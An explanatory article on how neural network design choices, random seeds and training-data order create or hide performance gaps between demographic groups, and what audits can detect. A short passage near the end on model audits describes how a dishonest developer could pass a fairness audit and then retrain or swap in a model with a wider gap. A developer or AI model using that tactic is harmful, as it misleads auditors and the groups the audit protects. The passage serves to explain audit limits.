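# Group bias caused by neural network design and training choices, and how well audits can detect it

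## What it means for a design choice to cause group bias

Group bias in a neural network is a systematic difference in how well the network works for different groups of people, such as women and men, or younger and older patients. People usually blame the training data, such as a set of face images with few dark-skinned women or medical records that reflect unequal care. But two networks trained on the same data can also differ in how they treat groups, because their developers made different technical decisions. Researchers have found such effects in systems for face analysis, speech and text. The effects are easy to miss because both networks may have the same overall accuracy.

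### How developers train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A network that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, for example, takes in each image as a grid of numbers, combines those numbers with its weights in many successive layers, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. To train the network, the developer supplies thousands of X-rays, each labelled with whether the patient had pneumonia. A loss function calculates a number, the loss, that measures how far a score is from its label, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the average loss. After many rounds of this, the scores begin to match the labels.

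*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes the steps around this core with the example of a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan. With records on 1,000 people, the developers might train on 600, use 100 to compare versions of the model, and keep 300 to measure how well the chosen version works on new people. They usually choose the version that performs best on the 100, normally judged by average performance.

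A *design choice* is anything the developer sets other than the data. Design choices include the architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect), the loss function, the optimiser, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Developers decide how long to train, whether to add altered copies of the training images (augmentation), and whether to compress the network so that it runs on a phone. They also pick a random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, but different seeds can produce different networks.

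These choices matter because the data alone never determine what a network will do with new cases. In the pneumonia example, one rule might rely on the state of the lungs and another on signs that the image came from a portable intensive-care scanner, and both could fit the training images equally well. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) lists the scanner shortcut among the known failures of medical models. A learning method's preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is its *inductive bias*, where "bias" has no moral meaning. *Regularisation* is any constraint or penalty, such as a penalty on large weights, that pushes training towards simpler or smoother solutions.

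### How an average hides a gap

A model's score is turned into a decision by a *decision threshold*, the score above which the output counts as a positive. At a threshold of 0.5, a patient with a score of 0.4 goes home. The simplest arrangement that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes uses the same threshold for everybody. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a condition whom the model classes as not having it. If 100 women arrive with heart attacks and the model misses 30 of them, its false negative rate for women is 30%. A lower threshold would catch more of them but cause more false alarms, so a false negative rate depends on both the model and its threshold.

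A *group gap* is the difference between two groups of people in a model's error rate or in another stated measure. When one group is small, an average can hide a very large gap. Suppose a model is right for 96% of people in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and for 76% of people in the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 76% = 91.2% + 3.8% = 95%.

If one group makes up 5% of the data, a model that is right for 96% of the larger group and 76% of the smaller one has an overall accuracy of 95%. A model that is right for 95% of each group has the same overall accuracy, but the first model fails the smaller group almost five times as often. The smaller group has little effect on the average. If the first model's accuracy on that group fell from 76% to 56%, its overall accuracy would drop by only one point. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives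 a similar example of two hiring models with equal overall accuracy, only one of which is equally accurate for both groups of candidates.

Breaking accuracy down by group is useful but can still mislead. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The error rate was higher for women, at 7.2% compared with 2.4% for men. But the false negative rate, the share of blond people labelled "not blond", was 63% for men and 19% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, so the networks could label nearly every man "not blond" and still have a low error rate for men. Which group does worse depends on the measure, so any claim about a gap has to state the measure used.

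*Hidden bias* is a group gap that does not show up in overall accuracy or in the checks people have actually run. A team that computed only accuracy by sex may miss a gap that would be obvious to a team that computed false negative rates by sex.

### Four sources of a gap

The data may hold too few examples of a group. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose heart-attack model misses more women than men. After she retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks, it performs better for women. But Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that underrepresentation need not harm a group if the same decision rule is best for everyone. In their earlier work on detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, a larger share of women in the training data slightly improved results for both women and men.

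Adding more data of the same kind does not fix biased labels. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, a colleague trains a model to pick laboratory technicians from their résumés, using human ratings as labels. The model favours men. He adds many more women to the data, but the result doesn't change because the ratings are skewed. Petersen and colleagues note that if the test set contains the same systematic label errors, nobody can detect them by testing on it.

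Sometimes the task is harder for one group. In a 2020 study by Larrazabal and colleagues, models did worse on women than on men for some lung conditions, even after training only on women. Breast tissue obscures part of a frontal chest X-ray, which Petersen and colleagues suggest as one reason for this gap.

Even the best possible model can produce a gap of this kind. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proves results to this effect, and a small example shows why. Suppose a blood test comes back high or low, and in both groups 60% of people with a high result have the disease, against 20% of people with a low one. The ideal model gives scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flags everyone with a high result. It then misses 25% of those who are ill in a group where half the people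 have high results, and 57% in a group where only a fifth do. A different threshold would change these figures, but no other model could estimate the risks better from this test.

The remaining source is the design choice. Suresh and Guttag use the term *learning bias* for cases in which modelling choices amplify differences in performance. There is a hint of this in the X-ray study. Its networks were flexible enough, in principle, to apply the best rule for each sex, since a patient's sex is easy to read from a chest X-ray. But they did worse on whichever sex was in the minority than networks trained on that sex alone. Petersen and colleagues attribute such failures to inductive bias, optimisers that search only locally, small minority samples, and a loss that averages over everyone and so favours the majority.

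Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, put much of this into one formula. For groups 0 and 1,

expected gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

N is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make. B is model bias, the error that arises when the method's typical prediction differs from the best one, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. V is variance, the error due to chance in which training examples the developer drew. A harder task raises N, and a shortage of examples mostly raises V. Design choices affect B and V but not N. The formula assumes the labels are correct, so it does not account for biased labels.

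### Same data, different choice, different gap

Saying that a design choice caused a gap means that the gap would have been different if the developer had kept the same data but changed that choice. This claim is counterfactual, so it must specify the alternative choice. For example, "compression caused the gap" is incomplete without "compared with leaving the network uncompressed".

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give about the clearest illustration available of a design choice causing group bias. They fitted the same linear classifier twice to a dataset in which the best dividing line for the majority differs from the best one for the minority. Minimising the average error gave 97% accuracy for the majority and 58% for the minority. Minimising the error of whichever group was doing worse gave 83% and 82%. The data and architecture stayed fixed, so changing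 the objective alone reduced the gap from 39 points to one.

Słowik and Bottou report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. If the majority made up 90% of the population, overall accuracy would fall from about 93% to 83%. A design choice can therefore cause a gap without being a mistake, and removing the gap can greatly reduce accuracy for the better-served group. Petersen and colleagues call equalising groups by making one worse off "leveling down", and consider it especially hard to defend in medicine.

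The counterfactual form is practical because it does not require knowing how much harder a task is for one group, which usually cannot be measured. Chen and colleagues observe that the noise terms cancel when two models are compared on the same data. The comparison therefore isolates the contribution of design.

A difference in bias between two networks can also be due to chance. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six training runs of a speech model that differed only in their random seed, yet produced different levels of inequality between demographic groups. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times wider than the margin of error calculated from a single run. Someone who trains one network with regularisation and one without, and finds different gaps, may therefore be seeing only the effect of the seed. A claim that a design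 choice causes bias has to be about its effect across many runs.

### Is bias "a data problem"?

In June 2020 an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes the dispute that followed and considers LeCun's view popular among AI researchers. Stinson's counterexample involves no machine learning and no errors in the data. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

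In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a machine-learning researcher at Google, argues that design choices can cause group bias in neural networks. Everyone in the field accepts that the architecture, loss function and optimiser affect how the final model behaves. If they affect its accuracy, it would be odd if they did not also affect how its errors are distributed. Hooker compares training to building a house from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere. A standard loss rewards average accuracy, but real datasets contain many rare features, and these are often the features of protected groups. Choices that make a model worse on rare features therefore make it worse for those groups. Hooker argues that compression and privacy protection do this, and that stopping training early can too, because networks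 learn rare features late.

Repairing the data is also difficult in practice. Developers must know in advance which characteristics matter, and they need labels for those characteristics and for everything that can stand in for them. With millions of images or documents, they seldom have that knowledge or those labels.

The opposing argument is that design only exposes bias already in the data. Most of Hooker's examples concern groups that are rare in the training set, and Hooker grants that the bias a model learns in these cases stems from over- and under-representation. On this view, compression would not neglect any group if the network had enough good examples of everyone. Chen and colleagues likewise want developers to collect data to address small samples and missing variables before they constrain the model.

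In Słowik and Bottou's example, the choice of objective matters only because the two groups need different dividing lines. Their theorems show that, under mild conditions, a solution that minimises the worst group's error is also a stationary point (a place where the loss has no slope for the optimiser to follow) of the ordinary average loss on some reweighted mixture of the groups. In practice, changing the objective and changing the mix of data can therefore amount to the same fix. Słowik and Bottou conclude that those who attribute bias to the objective and those who attribute it to the data both have a point, if they state it precisely.

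But LeCun's slogan, read literally, is false. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) gives a simple argument against it. A model that makes no errors reproduces whatever disparity is in its training data. Once a model makes errors, as real models do, the disparity depends on which cases it gets wrong, and even data free of discrimination can yield a discriminatory model. And when the data do not fully determine the result, as in the six speech runs, they cannot explain why one network has a larger gap than another trained on the same data.

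### Who might notice

Developers are best placed to find a gap between groups and trace it to a design choice, because they hold the data and can retrain the model with a different choice. But they still need labels showing who belongs to which group. Hooker and colleagues note that cost and privacy often rule out collecting these labels, and Dombrowski and colleagues find that many medical imaging datasets lack adequate demographic information.

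A clinician who sees one patient's score cannot tell a false negative from a correct negative until the illness becomes apparent. Even then, a single case cannot show whether error rates differ between groups.

An outside auditor can compare groups over many cases if the smaller group includes enough people. Auditors' access varies. In an *output-only audit*, they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see weights or training records. That may be enough to establish a gap between groups, but showing that a design choice caused the gap requires a second model with the same data and a different design. The auditor's own decisions also affect the result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites an analysis in which design and evaluation choices gave one model very different fairness scores, which would allow an interested party to pick the most flattering one.

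## Architecture, hyperparameters and random seeds

Developers usually choose an architecture for its accuracy and address group gaps afterwards, if at all. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should consider these gaps when choosing an architecture, because some architectures treat groups more equally than others. They tested this on face recognition at an unusually large scale. But research on random seeds makes their results harder to interpret, because the same architecture can produce quite different gaps when trained with a different seed.

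### Twenty-nine architectures for face recognition

A face identification system searches a gallery of other photographs for the person in a given photograph. A network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system picks the gallery photograph whose numbers are closest to those of the given photograph. Dooley and colleagues count an error if the chosen photograph shows someone else.

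Dooley and colleagues used two public datasets, CelebA (more than 200,000 images of 10,177 people) and VGGFace2 (3.1 million images of 9,131 people). They trained on a gender-balanced subset of each, so a shortage of men or women cannot explain the gaps they found, although the photographs may still differ in other ways, such as pose or lighting. The 29 architectures included convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches, and vision transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part. The researchers also varied three *hyperparameters*, which are settings that the developer fixes before training: the learning rate, the optimiser and the loss function. Each architecture was therefore trained 9 to 13 times, for a total of 355 runs.

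Their main measure was *rank disparity*. The rank of a photograph is the number of photographs of other people that the network places closer to it than a photograph of the same person. A rank of 0 is a correct match. Then

rank disparity = |average rank of men's photographs − average rank of women's photographs|.

If the average rank is 1 for men and 3 for women, the rank disparity is 2. One photograph with a rank of 500 adds as much to a group's total as 500 photographs with a rank of 1, so a few very bad matches can produce a large disparity.

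Among models with an error below 0.3, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Picking the most accurate model is therefore a poor way to find a fair one, although the most accurate models on VGGFace2, unlike those on CelebA, also had low disparity.

The hyperparameters also mattered. On CelebA, the Xception65 architecture achieved its best balance between error and disparity with one loss function, and Inception-ResNet did so with the other two. Comparing the two architectures under a single loss function could easily give the wrong impression of one of them.

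### What the architecture search gained

Dooley and colleagues then had a program search for an architecture with both low error and low disparity. They started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error on both datasets. A DPN repeats a block of three operations many times. Each operation had nine options, so there were 729 possible blocks. The program also chose the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. It trained each candidate briefly and continued only with the promising ones.

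On VGGFace2, the search found a network with an error of 3.66% and a rank disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the ordinary DPN. However, the paper elsewhere gives the DPN's error as 3.98%, which would make the new network better on both measures. The new network also did well on faces it had not seen in training. On a dataset with age labels, its accuracy was 80%, with a gap of 19 points between the age groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. The better of two DPNs had an accuracy of 72% and a gap of 22 points.

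The most striking result comes from CelebA, where Dooley and colleagues report a 98.9% reduction in rank disparity, to 0.03. Architecture alone did not achieve this. They also used label flipping, an existing method that deliberately mislabels some training examples from the better-served group. They applied it to all three networks that the search had found:

| Network | Error and rank disparity before flipping | Error and rank disparity after flipping |
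|---|---|---|
| SMAC_000 | 3.25%, 2.18 | 5.20%, 0.03 |
| SMAC_010 | 4.14%, 2.27 | 12.27%, 5.46 |
| SMAC_680 | 3.22%, 1.96 | 12.42%, 4.50 |

Flipping nearly eliminated the disparity in one network but more than doubled it in the other two, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

### Is the bias "inherent" to an architecture?

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". If so, retraining an architecture with another seed should give roughly the same gap between groups, and architectures with small gaps on one dataset should tend to have small gaps on another.

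The survey of 355 runs is thin evidence about the effect of architecture because it tried each combination of settings only once, so it cannot separate that effect from chance variation between runs. Dooley and colleagues retrained the best performers with three seeds each. Some, including VoVNet and DenseNet, varied widely between seeds, and VoVNet had been among the architectures with the best trade-offs on CelebA. On VGGFace2, only DPN and ReXNet were among the best. Repeating every run many times would have required much more computation, and the project already took 88,493 GPU hours.

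They also cite earlier work in which face recognition networks with random, untrained weights were already biased, in much the same way as trained ones. This is better evidence that architecture plays a role, because training cannot have caused that bias. But the result also depends on the photographs, because even an untrained network produces similar numbers for similar photographs, so it will tend to confuse people in whichever group's photographs look more alike.

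The study shows that gaps can vary a great deal between networks trained on the same balanced data. Calling the gap "inherent" is an overstatement, because it depends on the architecture, hyperparameters, data and seed together. Three seeds are too few to tell how much each contributes.

### When no model in the class can serve a group

An architecture defines a *model class*, the set of all functions the network could compute with different weights. If this class contains no good rule for some group, the architecture guarantees poor performance for that group. Than (2026) proves a theorem about such classes in *No-Free-Fairness*.

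Suppose a hormone level is spread evenly over a low, a middle and a high range. In group A, only people with high levels are ill. In group B, which makes up 10% of the population, people with low levels are ill as well. The model class consists of all rules of the form "ill if the level is above this cutoff". A cutoff at the bottom of the high range classifies everyone in group A correctly, but it misses the third of group B with low levels. No other cutoff does better for group B, however many records the developer collects.

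Call the lowest error that the class can reach for the badly served group *m*, and call the group's share of the population *p*. Let *r* be the error for everyone else divided by the error for this group, so that *r* = 1 means equal error rates. Than's theorem states that, for every model in the class,

overall error ≥ *r* × *m* if *r* ≤ 1, and overall error ≥ (1 − *p*) × *r* × *m* if *r* > 1.

The theorem holds because overall error is a weighted average of the two groups' errors. If those errors are equal, the overall error is the same as each group's, and the badly served group's error cannot fall below *m*. In the example, *m* is one third. The best cutoff has an overall error of 3.3%, all of it in group B, while equal error rates would require an overall error of at least 33%. The actual error is higher still, because the only cutoff that equalises the groups lies halfway through the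 low range, where the rule misclassifies half the people in each group.

A limited class of models may serve all groups equally badly, which leaves no gap between them. But if it serves one group well and the other badly, more data will not remove the gap, and the developer can close it only by making the better-served group worse off.

The theorem adds little to the obvious point that a model class with no good rule for a group will serve that group badly. It sets a minimum on what must be given up for equality, but offers no way to find out whether a real network has such a limit. It fits small or very simple models best, such as the linear classifier in Słowik and Bottou's example, where no single straight line suited both groups. Large networks are usually flexible enough to represent a good rule for each group, as Petersen and colleagues argued about chest X-rays, so the question is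 why training fails to find it. Than suggests that limited model classes might explain disparities in large language models, but gives no supporting measurements.

A companion theorem proves that no method learning from a finite sample can guarantee an expected ratio of errors below 1/4 on every task where the data are clean and a perfect rule exists. The theorem is meant to show that learning from a finite sample causes disparity even on such tasks. It shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that the error must be unequal, because a ratio of 1, which is perfect equality, also satisfies the bound.

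### Many models fit equally well

A flexible model class raises a different problem, because it may contain a rule that works for everyone alongside many that do not, and the usual tests may not distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. For example, if both the appearance of the lungs and the scanner used predict pneumonia in the training X-rays, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed may determine whether the network learns to rely on the lungs or the scanner.

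D'Amour and colleagues tested how random seeds affect accuracy across skin types in a system that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights of one layer, then measured accuracy for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, so an auditor would have found larger gaps between skin types in some copies than in others.

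Accuracy figures for small groups are noisy, so D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels at random to see how much variation chance alone would create. For type IV (798 images), only 3% of the shuffles produced as much variation as they had observed. The figure was 29% for type II (437 images) and about 50% for types III and V. One result at 3% among four tests is weak evidence, and they call the analysis exploratory.

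D'Amour and colleagues' language experiment is more convincing. They trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, and adapted each copy 20 times to the task of scoring how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The researchers then checked whether each model scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and a model's accuracy on the task barely predicted how much it relied on them.

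### The order of the training data

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the seed's effect on the starting weights from its effect on the order of the training examples. They trained small networks to predict, among other things, whether a person in US census data had a high income. They measured the gap between men and women as the average of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate.

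Training goes through the whole dataset many times, in a new order each time, and each pass is called an *epoch*. Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same sequence of data orders but different starting weights, and 50 with the same starting weights but different orders. They then compared how the gap changed from epoch to epoch. The average correlation between runs was 0.94 with the same orders and 0.04 with the same starting weights, so nearly all of the seed's effect came from data order.

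This happens because each batch of training examples shifts the weights slightly towards values that suit that batch, and the most recent batches have the most influence. Predictions for a large group hardly change, but those for a small group are less stable because the group has less data. Women with high incomes were the least represented group in the data, and the share whose predictions changed during training was almost twice that of any other group.

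Ganesh and colleagues could even set the gap deliberately. They trained existing networks for one more epoch on the same examples, reordered so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. This narrowed the gap about as well as standard methods for reducing bias. When they used one high earner for every three low earners instead, the gap widened, while overall performance held up.

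Ganesh and colleagues also found that the gap varied across the epochs of one run about as much as it did across 200 separate runs. A developer could therefore estimate the effect of the seed from one run instead of many, by saving the network after each of many epochs and testing every copy. Their networks were small, with a single hidden layer that had 64 units in most experiments. It is less clear that this would work for large networks, which usually finish training with much smaller weight updates.

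### Seeds against a design choice

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* directly compares the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly to compress the incoming audio before the language model processes it, in a much larger model that transcribes speech. The researchers tested every combination of three compression levels and three seeds. They measured the gap as the difference in word error rate between the worst- and best-served groups, divided by the overall word error rate.

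The random seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, and compression accounted for 8.3%. Compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap. So in the same nine models, a design choice can clearly affect one group gap while another varies mostly by chance.

Normal testing would not have exposed the unstable runs. The word error rates of six runs with different seeds differed by at most 0.04 points on audiobook recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a public collection. The run that did best on the audiobooks did worst on the public collection. All runs began from the same weights, and turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, left most of the variation in place. This fits Ganesh and colleagues' finding that data order matters most.

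Training on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 hours reduced the number of comparisons in which the seed had a larger effect than compression from 23 of 30 to 6. With 460 hours, the ethnicity gaps of two systems trained once each would need to differ by more than 0.30 to rule out the seed as the explanation. The researchers warn that such thresholds, which rest on six runs, are very rough and do not carry over to other systems.

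Recent medical studies have found that predictions for individual patients can be unstable in a related way. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally good models can give contradictory predictions for the same patient, across several medical tasks and architectures, and that this happens less with high-capacity models. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two simpler methods, a random forest and logistic regression, on data from more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. Their predictions differed noticeably for patients with cardiac diagnoses, but a subgroup defined by both age and diagnosis was too small to support a conclusion. Such differences need not create a gap between groups, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

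### Do larger or newer architectures have smaller gaps?

Researchers do not agree on which architectures are fairer, or even on whether larger networks are, which suggests that architecture has no stable effect. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Larger The Fairer?*, compared networks that recognise five skin diseases. Their unfairness score adds up how far each group's accuracy lies from overall accuracy. It ranged from 0.45 for the small network MnasNet 0.5 to 0.18 for the larger ResNet-18. Even with five times as much data from dark-skinned patients, MnasNet 0.5 scored 0.23. They concluded that larger networks are typically fairer, then searched for a small architecture that would be an exception and found one that scored 0.20.

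The light-skinned and dark-skinned images came from different collections, so differences in photography may account for some of the gap. A model can also score well while being inaccurate for both groups. SqueezeNet had one of the better scores, 0.22, but its accuracy was 16%, which is worse than guessing at random among five diseases. Network size was a poor predictor of the score across families, since MobileNetV2 scored better than a version of ProxylessNAS more than twice its size.

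*MoENAS* (2025), another architecture search, starts from the observation that making networks deeper and wider improves accuracy but worsens disparities. Dooley and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between a face recognition network's number of parameters and any of their five gap measures. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) searches over the architecture and the make-up of training batches together, with a loss tied to both. Searching them together makes sense if the best architecture depends on how it is trained. But the paper's accuracy comparison averages the five highest-scoring models of each architecture, so it doesn't show how much ordinary runs vary.

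Comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks often change more than the architecture. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) covers systems that detect attempts to fool face recognition, for example with a printed photograph. A transformer had smaller ethnic gaps than older methods, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. A smaller transformer without this pretraining had an error rate 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, put a transformer into a system that edits signs of a patient's sex out of X-rays. The edited images revealed less about sex than those from the original convolutional system. But the new system also used ImageNet weights and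 lacked some of the original's internal connections, and each version of it used only one random seed.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. They kept a large pretrained X-ray network fixed and changed only the *adapter*, the part that turns its output into diagnoses. The simplest version had only a linear layer for each diagnosis. The second added a small network with about 600,000 parameters, and the third, with 38 million, drew on several layers of the large network. They tested all three on eight diagnoses, using a test set in which every group had the same number of patients and the same disease rates. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it.

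The largest adapter was the most accurate for all eight diagnoses. For pneumonia, AUROC rose from 0.79 with no adapter to 0.81 with the small one and 0.86 with the largest. However, only the gaps between different X-ray views, such as frontal and side images, shrank fairly steadily as adapters grew. Compared with no adapter, racial gaps with the largest adapter were smaller for lung lesions but consistently larger for pneumonia. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must check gaps separately for each task.

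This is good evidence against a simple rule that more powerful adapters are fairer, or that they are less fair, but it does not show that adapters have no effect. Gupta and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the irregular pattern may be chance. AUROC also does not depend on the decision threshold, so it can miss gaps between groups that appear at a particular threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which draws on 702,206 images from ten datasets, finds that chest X-ray models have different false positive rates across racial groups at a shared threshold, but that their AUROC does not differ significantly.

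Even if each group had its own model, there would be a gap between groups, and some architectures may also amplify that gap more than others. Measuring this requires training a separate model on each group's data alone, which none of these comparisons included.

### What an audit of one model covers

An audit measures the gap between groups in one trained model. When a hospital's supplier retrains the system, even on the same data with the same code, the new model may have a different gap, and the change may not show up in its overall accuracy. The original audit is therefore weak evidence about the new model.

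To learn whether a training procedure reliably produces small gaps between groups, someone has to run it several times and audit each resulting model. Auditing several runs would also prevent a developer from training many models, publishing the audit of the fairest and then replacing that model with an ordinary one at the next update. But few outside auditors can retrain a model.

The alternative of auditing again after each update has its own difficulties. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) simulated audits that compare an updated model with its predecessor on the same labelled cases. The method used to calculate the margins of error affected how often they contained the true change in the gap, and methods that gave more definite answers were not necessarily more reliable. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies what an auditor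 can establish when the owner may change the model later. Its analysis assumes that updates preserve the property under audit, which ordinary retraining does not guarantee.

A model with fixed weights can still give different outputs, because the hardware and software that run it affect its calculations. *Same Model, Different People* finds that changes in arithmetic alone altered some individual decisions but none of the audit verdicts under the tests planned in advance. Running a language model in a faster, less precise format had a larger effect in one case. The share of people it classed as employed rose from 45% to 54%, and the difference in that share between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, enough to pass an audit with a limit of 5. The difference fell because the model classed more people as employed, and the model failed the audit again when the researchers held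 that share constant.

A dishonest developer would have more effective options. After passing an audit, they could train the model for one more epoch on the same data, in an order chosen to widen the gap between groups, as Ganesh and colleagues did. The overall accuracy would stay much the same.

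## Why networks favour the group they find easier

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and rely on them. This simplicity bias usually favours the group whose cases follow the simpler pattern, whereas random seeds can shift the gap between two groups in either direction. Simplicity bias can favour one group even when the data is balanced, with both groups the same size and with the same mix of labels.

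### What gradient descent learns first

Most optimisers use gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks this way on tasks such as telling animals from objects, and compared them with a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Early in training, the linear classifier explained most of what the network got right. In one task it accounted for 80% of the network's early performance, against 31% for a random classifier that was just as accurate. The networks later learned more complicated patterns, but they kept the simple one even after they fitted every training example.

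*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains how this order can arise. In a simple linear network whose weights start near zero, the weight on each pattern at first grows exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly the pattern is correlated with the labels. Suppose one pattern's correlation is twice as strong as another's, and both weights start at 0.001. By the time the first weight has grown by a factor of 1,000, to 1, the second has grown by a factor of only about 32 (the square root of 1,000), to about 0.03. For a while, the network's output barely depends on the second pattern. The loss levels off until the network starts to learn that pattern too.

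In this theory, a simple solution is one that the network can express with few units, such as neurons or convolutional filters. Simplicity therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

### How this produces a gap

A network might learn to diagnose a disease from scans of equal numbers of people in groups A and B. If one obvious sign separates the ill from the healthy in group A, but diagnosis in group B depends on a combination of faint signs, the network learns the obvious sign first because relying on it reduces the loss fastest. Its decision boundary (the dividing line between scans it classes as ill and as healthy) therefore initially suits group A.

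Most of the remaining errors are then in group B. Further training reduces them, but it starts from weights that already suit group A. A large network can also remove errors by memorising individual scans from group B, without learning the general pattern. Once it classifies every training scan correctly, little loss remains to push it towards a better rule, so it may still do worse on new patients from group B than on those from group A. Memorisation plausibly contributes to this gap, but the experiments below measure only the gap itself.

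Group B might do worse even with a network of its own, because its task is harder. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, separate this part of the gap from the part that joint training adds. They train one model on each group alone and call the difference in test accuracy the *estimated* gap. They then train a model on both groups together, and the difference in its accuracy between the groups is the *observed* gap. The *amplification factor* is

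*k* = observed gap / estimated gap.

Here is an example with invented accuracies:

| Training | Group A | Group B | Gap | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 92% | 86% | 6 points | – |
| First network, trained jointly | 91% | 82% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Second network, trained jointly | 70% | 67% | 3 points | 0.5 |

The first network amplifies the gap, mostly by doing worse on group B. The second has a much lower factor, but both groups would be better off with the first. The factor also does not show the size of the gap, since doubling a one-point gap matters less than leaving a ten-point gap unchanged.

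Measuring *k* requires group labels and the ability to retrain the model, so an output-only audit cannot do it. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) uses the same ratio to analyse ridge regression, a simple regularised linear model.

### The CIFAR-100 experiments

Bell and Sagun wanted groups of equal size whose difficulty they could control, so they began with pictures of animals and objects instead of people. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, and first measured how well a network could tell each pair of classes apart. ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers, told flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but was much worse at telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores.

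They joined these two pairs into one task, so that one label covered aquatic mammals and medium-sized mammals and the other covered flowers and carnivores. The easy pair served as one group and the hard pair as the other. Both groups had the same number of images and the same balance of labels, so knowing an image's group did not help predict its label.

ResNet-18 learned the easy group faster, although it eventually reached perfect training accuracy on both. On new images, the gap peaked after a few steps and then shrank slightly, but it stayed above the estimated gap. The joint model had twice as much training data as the separate ones, which might have affected the comparison. But the separate models were more accurate on average, so Bell and Sagun doubt that dataset size explains the larger gap. They found similar results with pictures of clothing and handwritten letters, though the amplification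 for letters was slight.

To estimate *k*, they repeated the experiment with 30 combinations of class pairs, fitted a line to the observed gaps as a function of the estimated ones, and took its slope as *k*. Fitting a line avoids dividing by estimated gaps close to zero. They also adjusted for how easily the network confused classes from different pairs.

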